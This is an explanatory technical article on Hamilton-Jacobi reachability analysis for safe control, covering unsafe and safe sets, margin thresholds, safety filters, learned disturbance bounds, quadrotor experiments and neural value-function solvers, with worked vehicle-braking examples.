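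*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) defines its unsafe tube as the states for which there is a disturbance signal that no control can escape. Read literally, this means ∃d ∀u, so the opponent chooses the disturbance in advance and the boat would be safe. But the paper computes the tube with the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which describes players who respond to each other, and under that equation the boat would be unsafe.

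The order ∀u ∃d has the opposite problem, because it lets the disturbance depend on the entire future control. Suppose a drone starts in the middle of a corridor 2 m wide. It can move sideways at up to 1 m/s, and the wind can push it sideways at up to 0.5 m/s. The drone can stay in the corridor forever by correcting its drift, but no plan fixed in advance can guarantee that it stays there. Under any such plan, steady full-strength winds from the left and from the right would lead to positions more than 2 m apart after just over 2 seconds, so at least one of those positions is outside the corridor.

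Wetzlinger and Althoff use this order for controllers that fix the input at the start of a time step while the disturbance varies during the step. The order is reasonable if the step is short and the drone can measure its position again afterwards. They also found that published definitions of backward reachable sets order the quantifiers differently, so they included the quantifiers in the names of their own sets.

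The position of the time quantifier also matters. Suppose a vehicle must take one of two roads. The left road crosses a patch of ice after 1 second and the right one after 3 seconds, and being on ice counts as failure. Every choice leads to failure at some time, so ∀u ∃t holds. But the two choices never put the vehicle on ice at the same time, so ∃t ∀u is false. Mitchell proves in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that the ∀u ∃t order correctly determines whether a safe control exists, and that the ∃t ∀u order can miss unsafe states.

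Mitchell also distinguishes this *minimal* tube from a *maximal* one, which contains the states from which at least one input leads to failure. The maximal tube is the right choice if the only input is a disturbance. If the input is the driver's control, the maximal tube includes the state of a vehicle parked 100 m from the wall, since the driver could accelerate into the wall.

To negate a statement, one swaps ∀ and ∃ and negates the condition that follows them, so the negation of "there is a strategy β such that every control fails" is "for every strategy β, some control succeeds". *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) defines the unsafe and safe sets this way for a finite horizon, so every state is in one or the other. The vehicle has a range of undecided distances between "absolutely unsafe" and "safe against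 the worst disturbance" because neither is the negation of the other.

A value of exactly 0 needs extra care, as it did for the thruster that can push only fully left or fully right. The boat example is adapted from Hirsch and colleagues, who also consider a current with the same limitation. The value is again 0, but this time the inexactness helps the controller, and the boat can always miss the post, even if only by a tiny distance. The usual theorem would wrongly class this state as unsafe. It needs an additional condition, which holds if the current can also take every strength in between. Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners should worry about this, and the problem does not arise when the value is strictly positive or strictly negative.

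### Absolute with respect to what?

"Absolutely" refers to every control and disturbance in the model, but not to any outside it. Derajić states explicitly that the value function depends on the specified dynamics, actuator limits, constraints and disturbance assumptions. Changing any of these can move the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

A vehicle 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s is absolutely unsafe with brakes of 5 m/s². With brakes of 8 m/s², it can stop within 7.14 m even against the worst disturbance, so the same position and speed are safe. Steering could also save it, but the one-dimensional model doesn't include steering. Whether a state is absolutely unsafe also depends on the failure set. If a rubber buffer makes contact at up to 2 m/s harmless, the vehicle only has to slow to 2 m/s, and the boundary of the absolutely unsafe set at 10 m/s moves from 8.33 to 8 m.

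Wider disturbance bounds shrink both the set of states that are guaranteed safe and the set that are absolutely unsafe. If the disturbance can reach 4 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², the distance needed to guarantee safety grows from 12.5 to 50 m, while the distance below which a state is absolutely unsafe falls from 8.33 to 5.56 m.

The bounds only have to be right at the edge of the safe set, however. Fisac and colleagues prove that a closed set that is controlled invariant for one range of disturbances stays so for another, provided that the new range lies within the old one at every state on the set's edge. A gust of 3 m/s² does no harm when the vehicle is moving at walking pace 100 m from the wall, but it could cause a crash at the edge of the safe set. In their quadrotor experiment, a fan produced a disturbance that the model didn't account for, and without an additional check of the model,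 the quadrotor could hit the ground even under the robust safety policy.

A short horizon overstates safety, as the earlier table of horizons showed, because it misses later failures. But a failure within one second is also a failure within two, so a computation over a short horizon can prove that a state is unsafe, though not that it is safe.

### When the outcome is random

So far the disturbance has had bounds but no probabilities, so between 8.33 and 12.5 m there is no way to tell a slightly dangerous state from an almost hopeless one. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* lists this as a weakness of worst-case analysis, which can be excessively conservative, and regards random dynamics as often more reasonable. But a yes-or-no set can also fail when the dynamics are random. If large gusts are improbable but still possible, nearly every state carries some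 risk, and the set of states with no risk may be tiny or empty.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the set with a probability. For a policy π, their *reachability estimation function* is

φ^π(x) = E[ max over t of 1_F(x_t) ],

where the trajectory x_0, x_1, … starts at x and follows π. The indicator 1_F is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, so its maximum along a trajectory is 1 if the trajectory ever fails. The expected value is therefore the probability of failure. If neither the dynamics nor the policy is random, φ can only be 0 or 1, and the states with φ = 1 are the ones lost under that policy.

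For the vehicle, suppose that d comes from a slope that stays the same throughout the stop and is equally likely to take any value from -1 to 1. With full braking from 10 m/s, a crash occurs if 5 + d is less than 50/p. For distances between 8.33 and 12.5 m, that gives

φ = 25/p - 2.

The probability of a crash is 8% at 12 m, 27% at 11 m, 50% at 10 m and 78% at 9 m. These figures are only as accurate as the assumed distribution of slopes, whereas the boundaries at 8.33 and 12.5 m depend only on the smallest and largest slopes it allows.

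A learning program can estimate φ from single steps, because

φ^π(x) = max{ 1_F(x), E[φ^π(x′)] },

where x′ is the next state. The probability is 1 if the system has already failed, and otherwise the average over the possible next states. The state must contain everything that affects the future, which in the example includes the slope. To make the updates converge, Ganai and colleagues multiply the second term by a discount factor slightly below 1. The learned number then understates distant risks. With a factor of 0.99, a certain failure 100 steps away gets only 0.37.

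The horizon matters even more than before, because a failure probability means little without a time span. A risk of one in a million per second amounts to 0.36% over an hour, but to near certainty over a year of continuous operation.

Ganai and colleagues also define an "optimal" φ, but they compute it for the policy with the lowest expected cost, so it may not be the lowest achievable probability of failure. Suppose one policy has a 30% chance of a scrape that costs 1, and another has a 10% chance of a crash that costs 10. Their expected costs are 0.3 and 1, so the optimal φ is 0.3, even though the second policy's probability of failure is 0.1.

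Probability also shows what it means to be outside the largest safe set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define that set for random dynamics by requiring that some policy keep every possible next state inside it, however improbable that state is. They then prove that from any state outside the set, no stationary policy is safe forever with probability 1. (A stationary policy chooses its action, or the probabilities of its actions, from the current state alone.)

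The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a policy stays safe forever with probability 1 from some state outside the set, and consider all the states from which it does so. The policy never leaves this collection, because if it could step from one of these states to a state with a positive risk of failure, the first state would have a positive risk too. The collection is therefore a controlled invariant set without failure states. Adding it to the largest such set would produce a larger one, which is impossible.

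The lemma rules out staying safe with probability 1, but not with probability 0.999. In the slope example, the vehicle at 12 m is outside the set that is safe for every slope, yet it still stops 92% of the time. So the lemma does not show that states outside the set are absolutely unsafe, which would require failure with probability 1 under every policy.

### What negative values still rank

Once failure is unavoidable, the value function still ranks failures by severity. With no disturbance, a vehicle 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s has V = -1, and a vehicle 5 m from the wall at the same speed has V = -5. Under full braking, they would stop 1 m and 5 m past the wall's position if the wall were not there. The square of the impact speed is v² - 10p, which equals -10V, so the first vehicle hits the wall at 3.2 m/s and the second at 7.1 m/s. Full braking is still the safest control, so a best-effort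 policy remains useful even when it cannot prevent the collision.

The ranking, however, depends on the margin function. If the designer sets ℓ to 1 outside the failure set and -1 inside it, the unsafe set stays the same, but every state in it has the value -1 and the two crashes look equally bad.

V also depends only on the worst moment of a trajectory. This is usually enough if failure ends the run, as a collision does, but not if the system can recover. Suppose failure means leaving a lane, and a car is already 2 m outside it. Its value is -2 both if it can return within a second without drifting further out and if it can never return but can stay at 2 m. Ganai and colleagues point out that a policy that minimises only the worst violation may commit any number of smaller ones, and may fail to return to the safe set even when it could. In lost states, they instead train the policy to minimise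 the discounted sum of violations, which depends on both their number and their size.

### Constraints learned from experts

Sometimes nobody can write down the failure set. For example, an off-road vehicle should avoid terrain that will make it roll over, but that terrain is hard to specify in a formula. *Inverse constraint learning* tries to infer the constraint from an expert's behaviour. It takes safe demonstrations and the reward the expert was pursuing, looks for states that would have brought more reward but that the expert avoided, and infers that those states are forbidden.

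Qadri and colleagues show that inferring a constraint from expert demonstrations recovers the unsafe set rather than the failure set. If the failure set is the positions of the trees in a forest, the unsafe set also includes every state from which hitting a tree is unavoidable. A successful expert never enters any of these states. An expert who must avoid only the trees therefore has the same best policies as one who must avoid the whole unsafe set, and we cannot tell which rule an expert was following, however much safe driving we observe.

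Their theorem describes an ideal case. The learner starts without any constraint and visits every state with some probability, because its objective rewards varied behaviour. The expert visits every state outside the unsafe set and none inside it. A perfect classifier that compares the two scores each state by the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visiting frequency to the expert's, which is infinite exactly on the unsafe set. Real experts do not visit every safe state, so a program may also forbid safe states that they never needed to visit. For example, if the gentle driver provided all the demonstrations, a vehicle 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s would appear to be in a forbidden state.

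Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car, whose state was its two position coordinates and heading, with a round obstacle of radius 1. The agile version had speed and turning inputs of up to 1.5 in either direction, and the other version's inputs were limited to 0.7. For each version they trained an expert, collected about 150 demonstrations and fitted a neural network to infer the constraint. They computed the true unsafe sets on a grid with 200 points per dimension. The inferred constraints resembled these sets, and the researchers attribute the errors to gaps in the demonstrations. For the agile car, the unsafe set was hardly larger than the obstacle, which may explain why earlier work with agile systems appeared to recover the failure set.

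The difference matters when engineers reuse the constraint on another machine. Obstacles such as trees are the same for every machine, but the unsafe set depends on the brakes. Suppose the demonstrations come from a car that brakes at 8 m/s², and the new machine is a loaded truck that brakes at 3 m/s². At 10 m/s the car needs 6.25 m to stop and the truck 16.7 m, so a constraint learned from the car would let the truck enter states where a crash is certain. A constraint learned from the truck would make the car keep 16.7 m away from every obstacle at that speed. Qadri and colleagues expect similar results with their two simulated cars. The sluggish car would collide if it used the agile car's constraint, and the agile car would take needlessly long routes if it used the sluggish car's.

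They propose collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. This would remove much of the dependence on any one machine, but the machines' capabilities would still limit how close the result can get to the failure set. For the car and the truck at 10 m/s, the states forbidden to both are those below 6.25 m, which is the car's unsafe set.

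## Dividing the safe set with a margin threshold

Engineers rarely know the brakes, the surface or the disturbances exactly, so the computed boundary of the safe set may be slightly wrong. If a controller lets a learned policy drive until V = 0, any error can put the vehicle in a state it cannot recover from. Controllers therefore usually intervene earlier, at some positive value of V.

That value is the *margin threshold* ε. It divides the safe set into the states with V ≥ ε and a *boundary band*, where 0 ≤ V < ε. With ε = 2 m, a vehicle approaching the wall at 10 m/s is in the band when it is between 10 and 12 m away, and outside the band at 12 m or more. For a parked vehicle, the band is the last 2 m in front of the wall. States in the band are still safe. For example, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s from 11 m away can brake fully and stop with 1 m to spare.

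### Every threshold gives a safe set

Intervening at ε only makes sense if a controller can then keep V from falling below ε. Fisac and colleagues prove that for any nonnegative ε, the states with V ≥ ε form a controlled invariant set, so a controller can keep the system in that set even against the worst disturbance. Their proof uses the long-horizon equation min{ ℓ - V, H } = 0, where H is the best rate of change of V that the controller can guarantee. The equation implies that H is never negative, so in every state some control keeps V from falling. If the system starts with V ≥ ε and uses these controls, V never drops below ε.

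This proof relies on the gradient of V, which doesn't exist at kinks, and a trajectory can run along a kink. A second argument needs no gradient. Subtract ε from the margin function everywhere. The lowest margin on every trajectory then falls by exactly ε. Subtracting the same number from every outcome doesn't change which control or disturbance is best, so the new value function is

V_new(x) = V(x) - ε.

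The states with V ≥ ε are therefore the largest safe set for a stricter problem, in which any margin below ε counts as failure. Everything that holds for largest safe sets also holds for them, including invariance (with the same caveat about values exactly on the boundary). When the vehicle is approaching the wall, V_new = p - 2 - v²/10, which is the original value function with the wall 2 m closer.

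An engineer can therefore change ε without solving the equation again. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, take advantage of this for a robot arm that sweeps objects across a table. The user shows the robot an image of an outcome to avoid, and the margin measures how little the current situation resembles that image. How much resemblance should count as failure depends on the user, so they set that threshold after training and apply it directly to the learned value function. This assumes that the network's errors are small. (Some forms of discounting used in learning break the identity, though theirs does not.)

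### The switching rule

A threshold turns the value function into a simple *safety filter*, a mechanism that checks a policy's action at run time and replaces it when safety requires:

u = the learned policy's control, if V(x) > ε;
u = the safest control, if V(x) ≤ ε.

The safest control has to take over at V = ε, because an instant later the state may be below the threshold. Fisac and colleagues use this rule with ε = 0 and call it "least-restrictive", since the policy can do anything in the interior of the set.

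Suppose an untrained policy always accelerates towards the wall, and the vehicle starts at rest 40 m away. With ε = 2 m, the filter takes over after about 2.8 s, when the vehicle is 21 m from the wall and approaching at 13.8 m/s. The vehicle then brakes fully over 19 m and stops 2 m from the wall. V stays at 2 m while it brakes, because the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount.

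The filter either leaves the policy's action unchanged or replaces it with the safest control. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) found that this rule kept a small wheeled robot safe in experiments but forced it to take the sharpest possible turns. A filter could instead make the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps V from falling. Fisac and colleagues prefer the safest control because it gives the largest predicted increase in V, which is useful when the prediction may be wrong.

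### A margin is neither a time nor a probability

A threshold of 2 m looks like a fixed amount of caution, but how long it lasts depends on the speed. Take two vehicles just above the threshold, one 12 m from the wall and approaching at 10 m/s, the other parked 2 m from the wall. Both now accelerate fully towards it. V falls at twice the vehicle's speed, once because the wall is getting closer and once because the braking distance is growing. For a vehicle with initial speed s, the value after t seconds is

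V = 2 - 2st - 5t².

The moving vehicle leaves the safe set after about 0.098 s and the parked one after about 0.63 s. If the filter checks V every 0.1 s, the moving vehicle can leave the safe set between checks. At one check V is just above 2, so the policy keeps control, and at the next V is -0.05. The filter then brakes fully, but the vehicle still hits the wall at 0.7 m/s.

| Speed towards the wall | Time for V to fall from 2 m to 0 | Threshold needed with checks every 0.1 s |
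|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.63 s | 0.05 m |
| 5 m/s | 0.18 s | 1.05 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.098 s | 2.05 m |
| 20 m/s | 0.050 s | 4.05 m |
| 30 m/s | 0.033 s | 6.05 m |

Two states with the same margin can also have different probabilities of failure. In the earlier example of a random slope, the vehicle at 12 m and 10 m/s had an 8% chance of crashing even under full braking. The parked vehicle has no chance of crashing, because its brakes can hold it on any slope in the example. Yet V, computed without a disturbance, is 2 for both.

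Some filters, such as *shields*, use a probability as the threshold. Shields block risky actions in systems with random dynamics. In one version that *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes, a shield allows an action only if the system can then, with the best later choices, avoid unsafe states for the next k steps with probability at least λ. In another, the action's probability of avoiding unsafe states only has to be at least λ times that of the best available action. If λ = 0.6 and the best action has a probability of 0.75, the minimum is 0.6 in the first version and 0.45 in the second. The meaning of these thresholds doesn't depend on the choice of units, but they require a model of the probabilities.

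The meaning of a margin threshold depends on how the designer scaled ℓ. If ℓ measures distance in decimetres instead of metres, V grows tenfold and a threshold of 2 means 20 cm instead of 2 m. More generally, applying a continuous, strictly increasing function to ℓ applies the same function to V. If the function maps zero to zero, the safe set doesn't change, but the other levels of V take new values. With ℓ = tanh(p), for instance, V never exceeds 1, so ε = 2 would exclude every state. If the margin takes only the values 1 and -1, there is no boundary band.

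If ℓ combines several constraints, ε tightens all of them. With the earlier speed limit of 15 m/s, a threshold of 2 moves the wall 2 m closer and lowers the limit to 13 m/s. If the designer had measured speed in km/h, the same threshold would lower the limit by only about 0.6 m/s.

Thresholds from different papers are therefore not comparable. Borquez and colleagues use 0.05 for their wheeled robot, where the margin is a distance. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses 0.001 for a robot hand, but applies it to a pessimistic estimate of a learned value, so the smaller number does not make its filter less cautious.

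### Allowing for the delay between checks

The 0.05 threshold on the wheeled robot allowed for the 2 cm spacing of the grid on which Borquez and colleagues had computed V, and for the time between control updates. In their simulations, one filter that switched only at the boundary clipped an obstacle because it reacted at the last moment. With the threshold, the real robot had no such collisions. Borquez and colleagues also suggest checking more often as the system approaches the boundary.

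However, a constant threshold that is large enough at 30 m/s is needlessly large at walking pace. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) calls hand-tuned thresholds ad hoc and replaces them with a set computed from the delay. The method treats the unsafe set as a new failure set and finds all states from which the system could enter it within one time step under worst-case control and disturbance. The filter takes over in those states. An ordinary reachability solver can compute them by minimizing over u instead of maximizing, with a horizon of one step. For the vehicle and a step of 0.1 s, the filter takes over 2.05 m before the boundary at 10 m/s, but only 5 cm before it at rest (last column of the table above).

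Borquez tested this on a simulated car that moves at a fixed 0.3 m/s and can only steer, in a 2 by 5.6 m enclosure with four round obstacles. The controller being filtered was designed to ignore the obstacles. Each entry in the table is the number of collision-free runs out of 100.

| Time between updates | Switching at V = 0 | Switching at the expanded set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 |
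| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 |

Switching at V = 0 fails nearly every time, so the delay is a serious problem even for a slow robot. The expanded set helps a great deal but still allows many collisions. Borquez attributes these to V, which assumes that the safest control can change continuously, while the car has to hold each control for a whole step. The grid may also contribute, since at 0.1 s the failed runs with the expanded set typically went 7.5 mm into an obstacle, less than the 2 cm between grid points. Results were better with longer steps, probably because the expansion assumes a controller that actively tries to crash, and the extra room this leaves grows with the step. The experiment did not include a hand-tuned ε, so we can't tell whether a well-chosen constant would have done as well.

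A filter can also test the proposed action instead of the current state. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a filter for a walking robot that can predict the next state under the proposed command and compare the best value achievable from there with a threshold. For the vehicle at 12 m and 10 m/s, such a filter would predict V = -0.05 and reject full acceleration in time, even with a threshold of 0. However, the filter then depends on the prediction being accurate.

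### Model error and lost freedom

Suppose the vehicle's brakes are worn and deliver 4 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² in the model. The filter takes over 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, where the model gives V = 2. The vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 2 m/s. To cover the worn brakes, ε would have to be at least v²/8 - v²/10, or v²/40, which is 2.5 m at 10 m/s and 10 m at 20 m/s. A threshold of 2 m is enough only up to about 9 m/s.

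It is better to put an error of known size into the model. The earlier disturbance bound of 1 m/s² gives V = p - v²/8, so the required distance grows with speed, as it should. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) makes friction an input to a learned value function for a car near the limit of its tyres' grip, so the filter can use the safe set for the current road surface. In simulation, this kept the car on 11 tracks that were not used in training, across the whole range of friction tested. The friction estimate still has to be right, because a safe set computed for too much grip includes states from which the car cannot recover. A constant ε is most useful for the small errors that remain after the known ones are in the model.

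The margin restricts the policy mostly close to the wall. At a distance of 12 m, ε = 2 m lowers the highest permitted approach speed only from 11.0 to 10 m/s, but at 3 m the drop is from 5.5 to 3.2 m/s. Within 2 m of the wall, the policy has no control, so a vehicle that has to park half a metre from a loading dock can't do so. In a corridor 3 m wide, no position is more than 1.5 m from a wall, so the set with V ≥ 2 is empty and the filter never lets the policy act.

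Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues point out in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* that overriding a policy while it is still learning can also make learning extremely slow. A policy trained without regard for the boundary may keep driving towards it, and control then switches rapidly between the policy and the safety controller. A larger ε moves that boundary further into the region where the policy has to work.

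### Estimating the model error from data

Fixed bounds on the model error, like a fixed ε, are too wide in most states and may be too narrow in a few. Fisac and colleagues instead estimate the bounds from data. They treat the disturbance as an unknown but fixed function of the state, d(x), which contains everything the model leaves out. They can then measure the disturbance at each moment of driving or flying. If the model predicts an acceleration of 5 m/s² and the vehicle achieves 4.6 m/s², the disturbance in that state is -0.4 m/s².

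To extend these measurements to states the system hasn't visited, they use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that assumes nearby states have similar disturbances. For every state it returns a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is small near the data and large far from it. The bound at each state is

mean - zσ ≤ d(x) ≤ mean + zσ,

where z is 1.96 if the interval is to contain the disturbance with 95% probability. A solver then computes V with these bounds, which differ from state to state. A higher probability gives wider bounds and a smaller safe set, which may even be empty.

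The 95% applies to each state separately. Guarantees based on reachability traditionally assumed that the bounds are right in all states at once, and the probability of that can be far lower than 95%.

### Why one correct level is enough

Because every level is invariant, the bounds don't have to be right everywhere. Fisac and colleagues prove, as a corollary, that if the bounds are right in all states where V equals some number α ≥ 0, the safest control keeps the system in the set V ≥ α, even if the bounds are wrong everywhere else. The set is invariant under the assumed disturbances, and this depends only on the disturbances at its edge. A state that starts in the set would have to cross level α to reach the failure set, which it cannot do while the safest control is acting.

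Suppose ice covers the last 3 m in front of the wall, while the model assumes dry track everywhere. The model is then wrong at the ordinary boundary, V = 0, for example for a vehicle 2.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s. But an approaching vehicle with V = 3 is at p = 3 + v²/10, so it has not yet reached the ice. If the filter starts braking at V = 3 or earlier, the vehicle stops before the ice, however slippery it is.

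The corollary does not establish which level to use or whether a correct one exists. A controller has to infer both from its measurements.

### Checking the bounds during operation

In the earlier framework of Akametalu and colleagues, the threshold starts at 0 and rises when the model looks unreliable. The program continuously measures the disturbance and compares it with the predicted bounds. If the measurement comes too close to the edge of the bounds or falls outside them, the program raises the threshold to the current value of V and switches to the safest control. The threshold does not fall until the program has computed a new model. This keeps the system safe if the bounds are right on at least one level of V between 0 and the new threshold.

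Fisac and colleagues replace this distance with a probability, in two versions. The global version estimates the probability, given all data so far, that at least one level between 0 and the current V has correct bounds throughout. If this probability falls below a chosen minimum, the system switches to the safest control. The estimate gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever, but it is hard to compute because a level contains infinitely many states and the numerical methods they had could handle only about 25 at once.

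The local version checks only the current state. Suppose the earlier data gave a mean disturbance of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², giving 95% bounds of ±0.98 m/s². If new measurements shift the mean to 0.8 m/s², the probability that the disturbance lies within the old bounds falls from 95% to about 64%. If the chosen minimum is 80%, the filter takes over, even if V is still well above 0. It returns control once the probability is back above the minimum. This version is fast enough to run in flight, but it guarantees only that V is unlikely to fall at that moment.

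Retreating to a higher level is a stopgap while the program recomputes the safe set, which can take a long time for larger systems. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, consider the retreat overly conservative. They sped up the recomputation by starting from the previous value function and solving on a coarse grid before refining. For a quadcopter model with ten state variables, split into three subsystems, this cut an update from about three hours to two minutes.

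### The quadrotor and the fan

Fisac and colleagues tested their framework on real quadrotors learning to follow a changing target height. The model had two state variables, height and vertical velocity, and failure meant touching the floor or the ceiling at 2.8 m. A learning program adjusted the flight controller's gains, while the filter could override the controller's thrust commands.

In the first experiment, the learning program started in mid-air with all its gains at zero, so it first let the quadrotor fall. The filter used fixed disturbance bounds of ±1.5 m/s² and no online check. When the quadrotor reached the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and caught it just above the floor. Control then switched back and forth there between the filter and the learning program for a while, which slowed the learning because the program learns only from the effects of its own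 commands. The quadrotor never crashed, and the program managed to climb after about 40 s and was roughly following the target after 60 s.

The second experiment added the Gaussian process and the local check. After 10 s of flight, the program had little data, and the new disturbance bounds it computed were too narrow, which made the safe set too large. The check detected this when measured disturbances approached the edge of the bounds, and the filter kept the quadrotor from following its target down to the floor. With 20 s of data, the program computed a third safe set, smaller than the second but larger than the original, and the quadrotor could follow its target again. So the framework can keep the quadrotor safe even when its estimate of the safe set is wrong, as early estimates may be because they rest on so little data.

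For the third experiment, they used a lighter quadrotor, which wind affects more, and bounds of ±2 m/s² that amply covered normal flight. About 45 s into the flight, they switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect was strongest near the ground. To hold its position, the quadrotor had to use more of its motors' power for balance, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model didn't include.

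Without the online check, the quadrotor followed its target down into the airflow and hit the ground several times, and the same thing happened when the target descended again. The filter was active, but its model was wrong where the filter needed to intervene. With the check, the program detected the mismatch as the quadrotor descended, and the filter took over while there was still room. The quadrotor stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

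The comparison shows one trajectory with the check and one without, so it doesn't show how often the check would succeed. The fan was also a favourable case. Its effect faded with height, so the bounds were probably still right on some higher levels, and the mismatch built up gradually enough for the program to detect it. The theory makes a similar assumption, that the disturbance changes at a limited rate from one state to the next.

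Ice with a sharp edge would be harder to handle. Suppose a vehicle reaches the ice 3 m from the wall at 5 m/s, with ε = 0. V is 0.5, and every measurement so far has matched the model, so neither the value nor the local check triggers an intervention. If the ice reduces braking to 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 6.25 m to stop and hits the wall at 3.6 m/s. A fixed threshold of 3 m would have prevented the crash.

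## Learning the value function when a grid is too large

Grids become impractical beyond about six state variables, and a common model of a quadrotor has 13. A neural network that takes the state as input and returns V can work with fewer than a million parameters. Training it is difficult because ordinary supervised learning needs examples of correct values, which aren't available until the problem has been solved.

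One main way around this is to train the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which requires a model of the dynamics. The other is reinforcement learning, which needs only examples of transitions from one state to the next. However, researchers modify the equation to make the learning converge, and this can change which states count as safe.

### Training a network on the equation

The best-known method of the first kind is *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020). Its network takes a state and a time and returns V(x, t). The training program picks random states and times, computes the network's value and derivatives there, and inserts them into the left-hand side of the variational inequality,

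min{ ℓ - V, ∂V/∂t + H } = 0.

If the result isn't zero, its size, called the *residual*, counts as an error, and the program adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

Suppose the network for the vehicle and the wall initially outputs V = p at all times. For a vehicle approaching at 10 m/s, ℓ - V is 0, ∂V/∂t is 0 and H is -10, so the residual is 10, compared with 0 for the correct solution.

The loss has a second part, which requires V to equal ℓ at the end time. Without it, the network could satisfy the equation by returning the same very low number everywhere. Training starts at the end time, where V is known, and gradually extends the horizon backwards.

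The choice of activation function matters because the equation consists largely of derivatives. Most networks use ReLU, which makes the output piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps between pieces. Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions instead, which represent gradients better. They demonstrated the method on a nine-variable problem in which several vehicles avoid each other and a ten-variable problem in which two cars pass through a narrow gap.

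But a low residual doesn't guarantee a correct value function. The zigzags in the earlier tent example satisfy their equation everywhere except at the kinks. A network can approximate one by rounding the kinks slightly, and the rounded parts are so small that random samples rarely land on them. The average residual is then small even though the function is wrong.

### Adding simulated examples

Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, found that DeepReach could fail even on a very small problem. Their drone moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling 3 m apart, and its state is its height, velocity and a constant that sets the strength of its motor. DeepReach learned a function that greatly overstated the safe set.

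One remedy is to train the network to match approximate values from *model predictive control*, which plans by simulating possible futures and choosing the best. From a random starting state, the program tries 100 random variations of a control sequence and keeps the one whose trajectory has the highest minimum margin. It does this for ten rounds, each time varying the sequence it kept from the previous round. The minimum margin on the best trajectory becomes the label for the starting state.

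For a vehicle 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the true value is 5 m, and a sequence that brakes slightly late might give a label of 4.6 m. Apart from simulation errors, the label cannot exceed the true value over the simulated horizon, because an actual control sequence achieves it. The states along each trajectory also get labels, so 300 starting states gave about 10,000 labels for the drone in roughly a second.

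The network first learns from the labels alone, then from the labels and the equation together while the horizon grows. Random search gets worse over long horizons, so the program makes new labels each time the horizon grows by 0.2 s. For each label, it simulates only a short stretch and uses the network's value for the rest. The last phase penalises false-safe states much more heavily than other errors.

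The table gives the share of the state space that the researchers could certify, using a statistical test, as at least 99.9% safe, except in the last row, which gives the share of the true set that each method recovered. The DeepReach column is for a later version that builds the end condition into the network.

| System | State variables | DeepReach | Labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone between floor and ceiling | 2, plus motor constant | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
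| Racing car on a track | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
| Publisher-subscriber network | 40 | 38.2% | not reported | 97.1% |

The drone's true safe set fills 26.2% of its state space, so the combined method found nearly all of it. Training on labels alone did badly even with about ten million labels, because the network also learned their noise. When the horizon was not extended gradually, the certified share fell to zero for the two harder vehicles, the quadrotor and the racing car. The car also needed a lot of data. The method certified nothing with 150,000 starting states, 53% with 210,000, and 76% with 300,000.

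The 40-variable problem is easier than its size suggests because one variable, the "publisher", influences 39 "subscribers" that don't influence each other. The problem therefore splits into 39 problems with two variables each, which is also how the researchers know the true answer. Training took about three hours, roughly the same as for the quadrotor, compared with five for the racing car. Feng and colleagues conclude that the computation needed depends more on the problem's complexity than on its number of variables. Their method doesn't yet handle disturbances.

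Once trained, the network computed the safest control for the racing car in about 2 ms, compared with 39 ms for planning by simulation.

### Comparing next states instead of gradients

V has kinks, and a network that must represent V's gradient everywhere can perform poorly near them. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, September 2026) therefore returns to dynamic programming, which computes V from its values one time step later.

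Since the safest control is almost always an extreme, the program compares only the extremes. For the approaching vehicle, it simulates one step of full braking and one of full acceleration, and picks whichever leads to the higher value. With several controls, it tests each one while holding the others fixed, and it does the same for the disturbances. This takes two evaluations of V per control or disturbance and no gradients. A second network learns to imitate the choices.

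The method also divides the horizon into time windows and trains a separate network for each, starting with the last. It corrects each network with simulated runs, freezes it, and uses it as the end condition for the window before. Because the later networks are already frozen, the labels for earlier windows don't shift during training.

Feng and colleagues compared this with the 2025 method and with reinforcement learning:

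| Problem and measure | Gradient-free | DeepReach with labels | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor and gate, 13 variables: certified share of states | 3.65% | 0% | 0% |
| Quadrotor and gate: successful runs from random states | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Two cars in a narrow passage, 10 variables: successful runs from safe starts | 99.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
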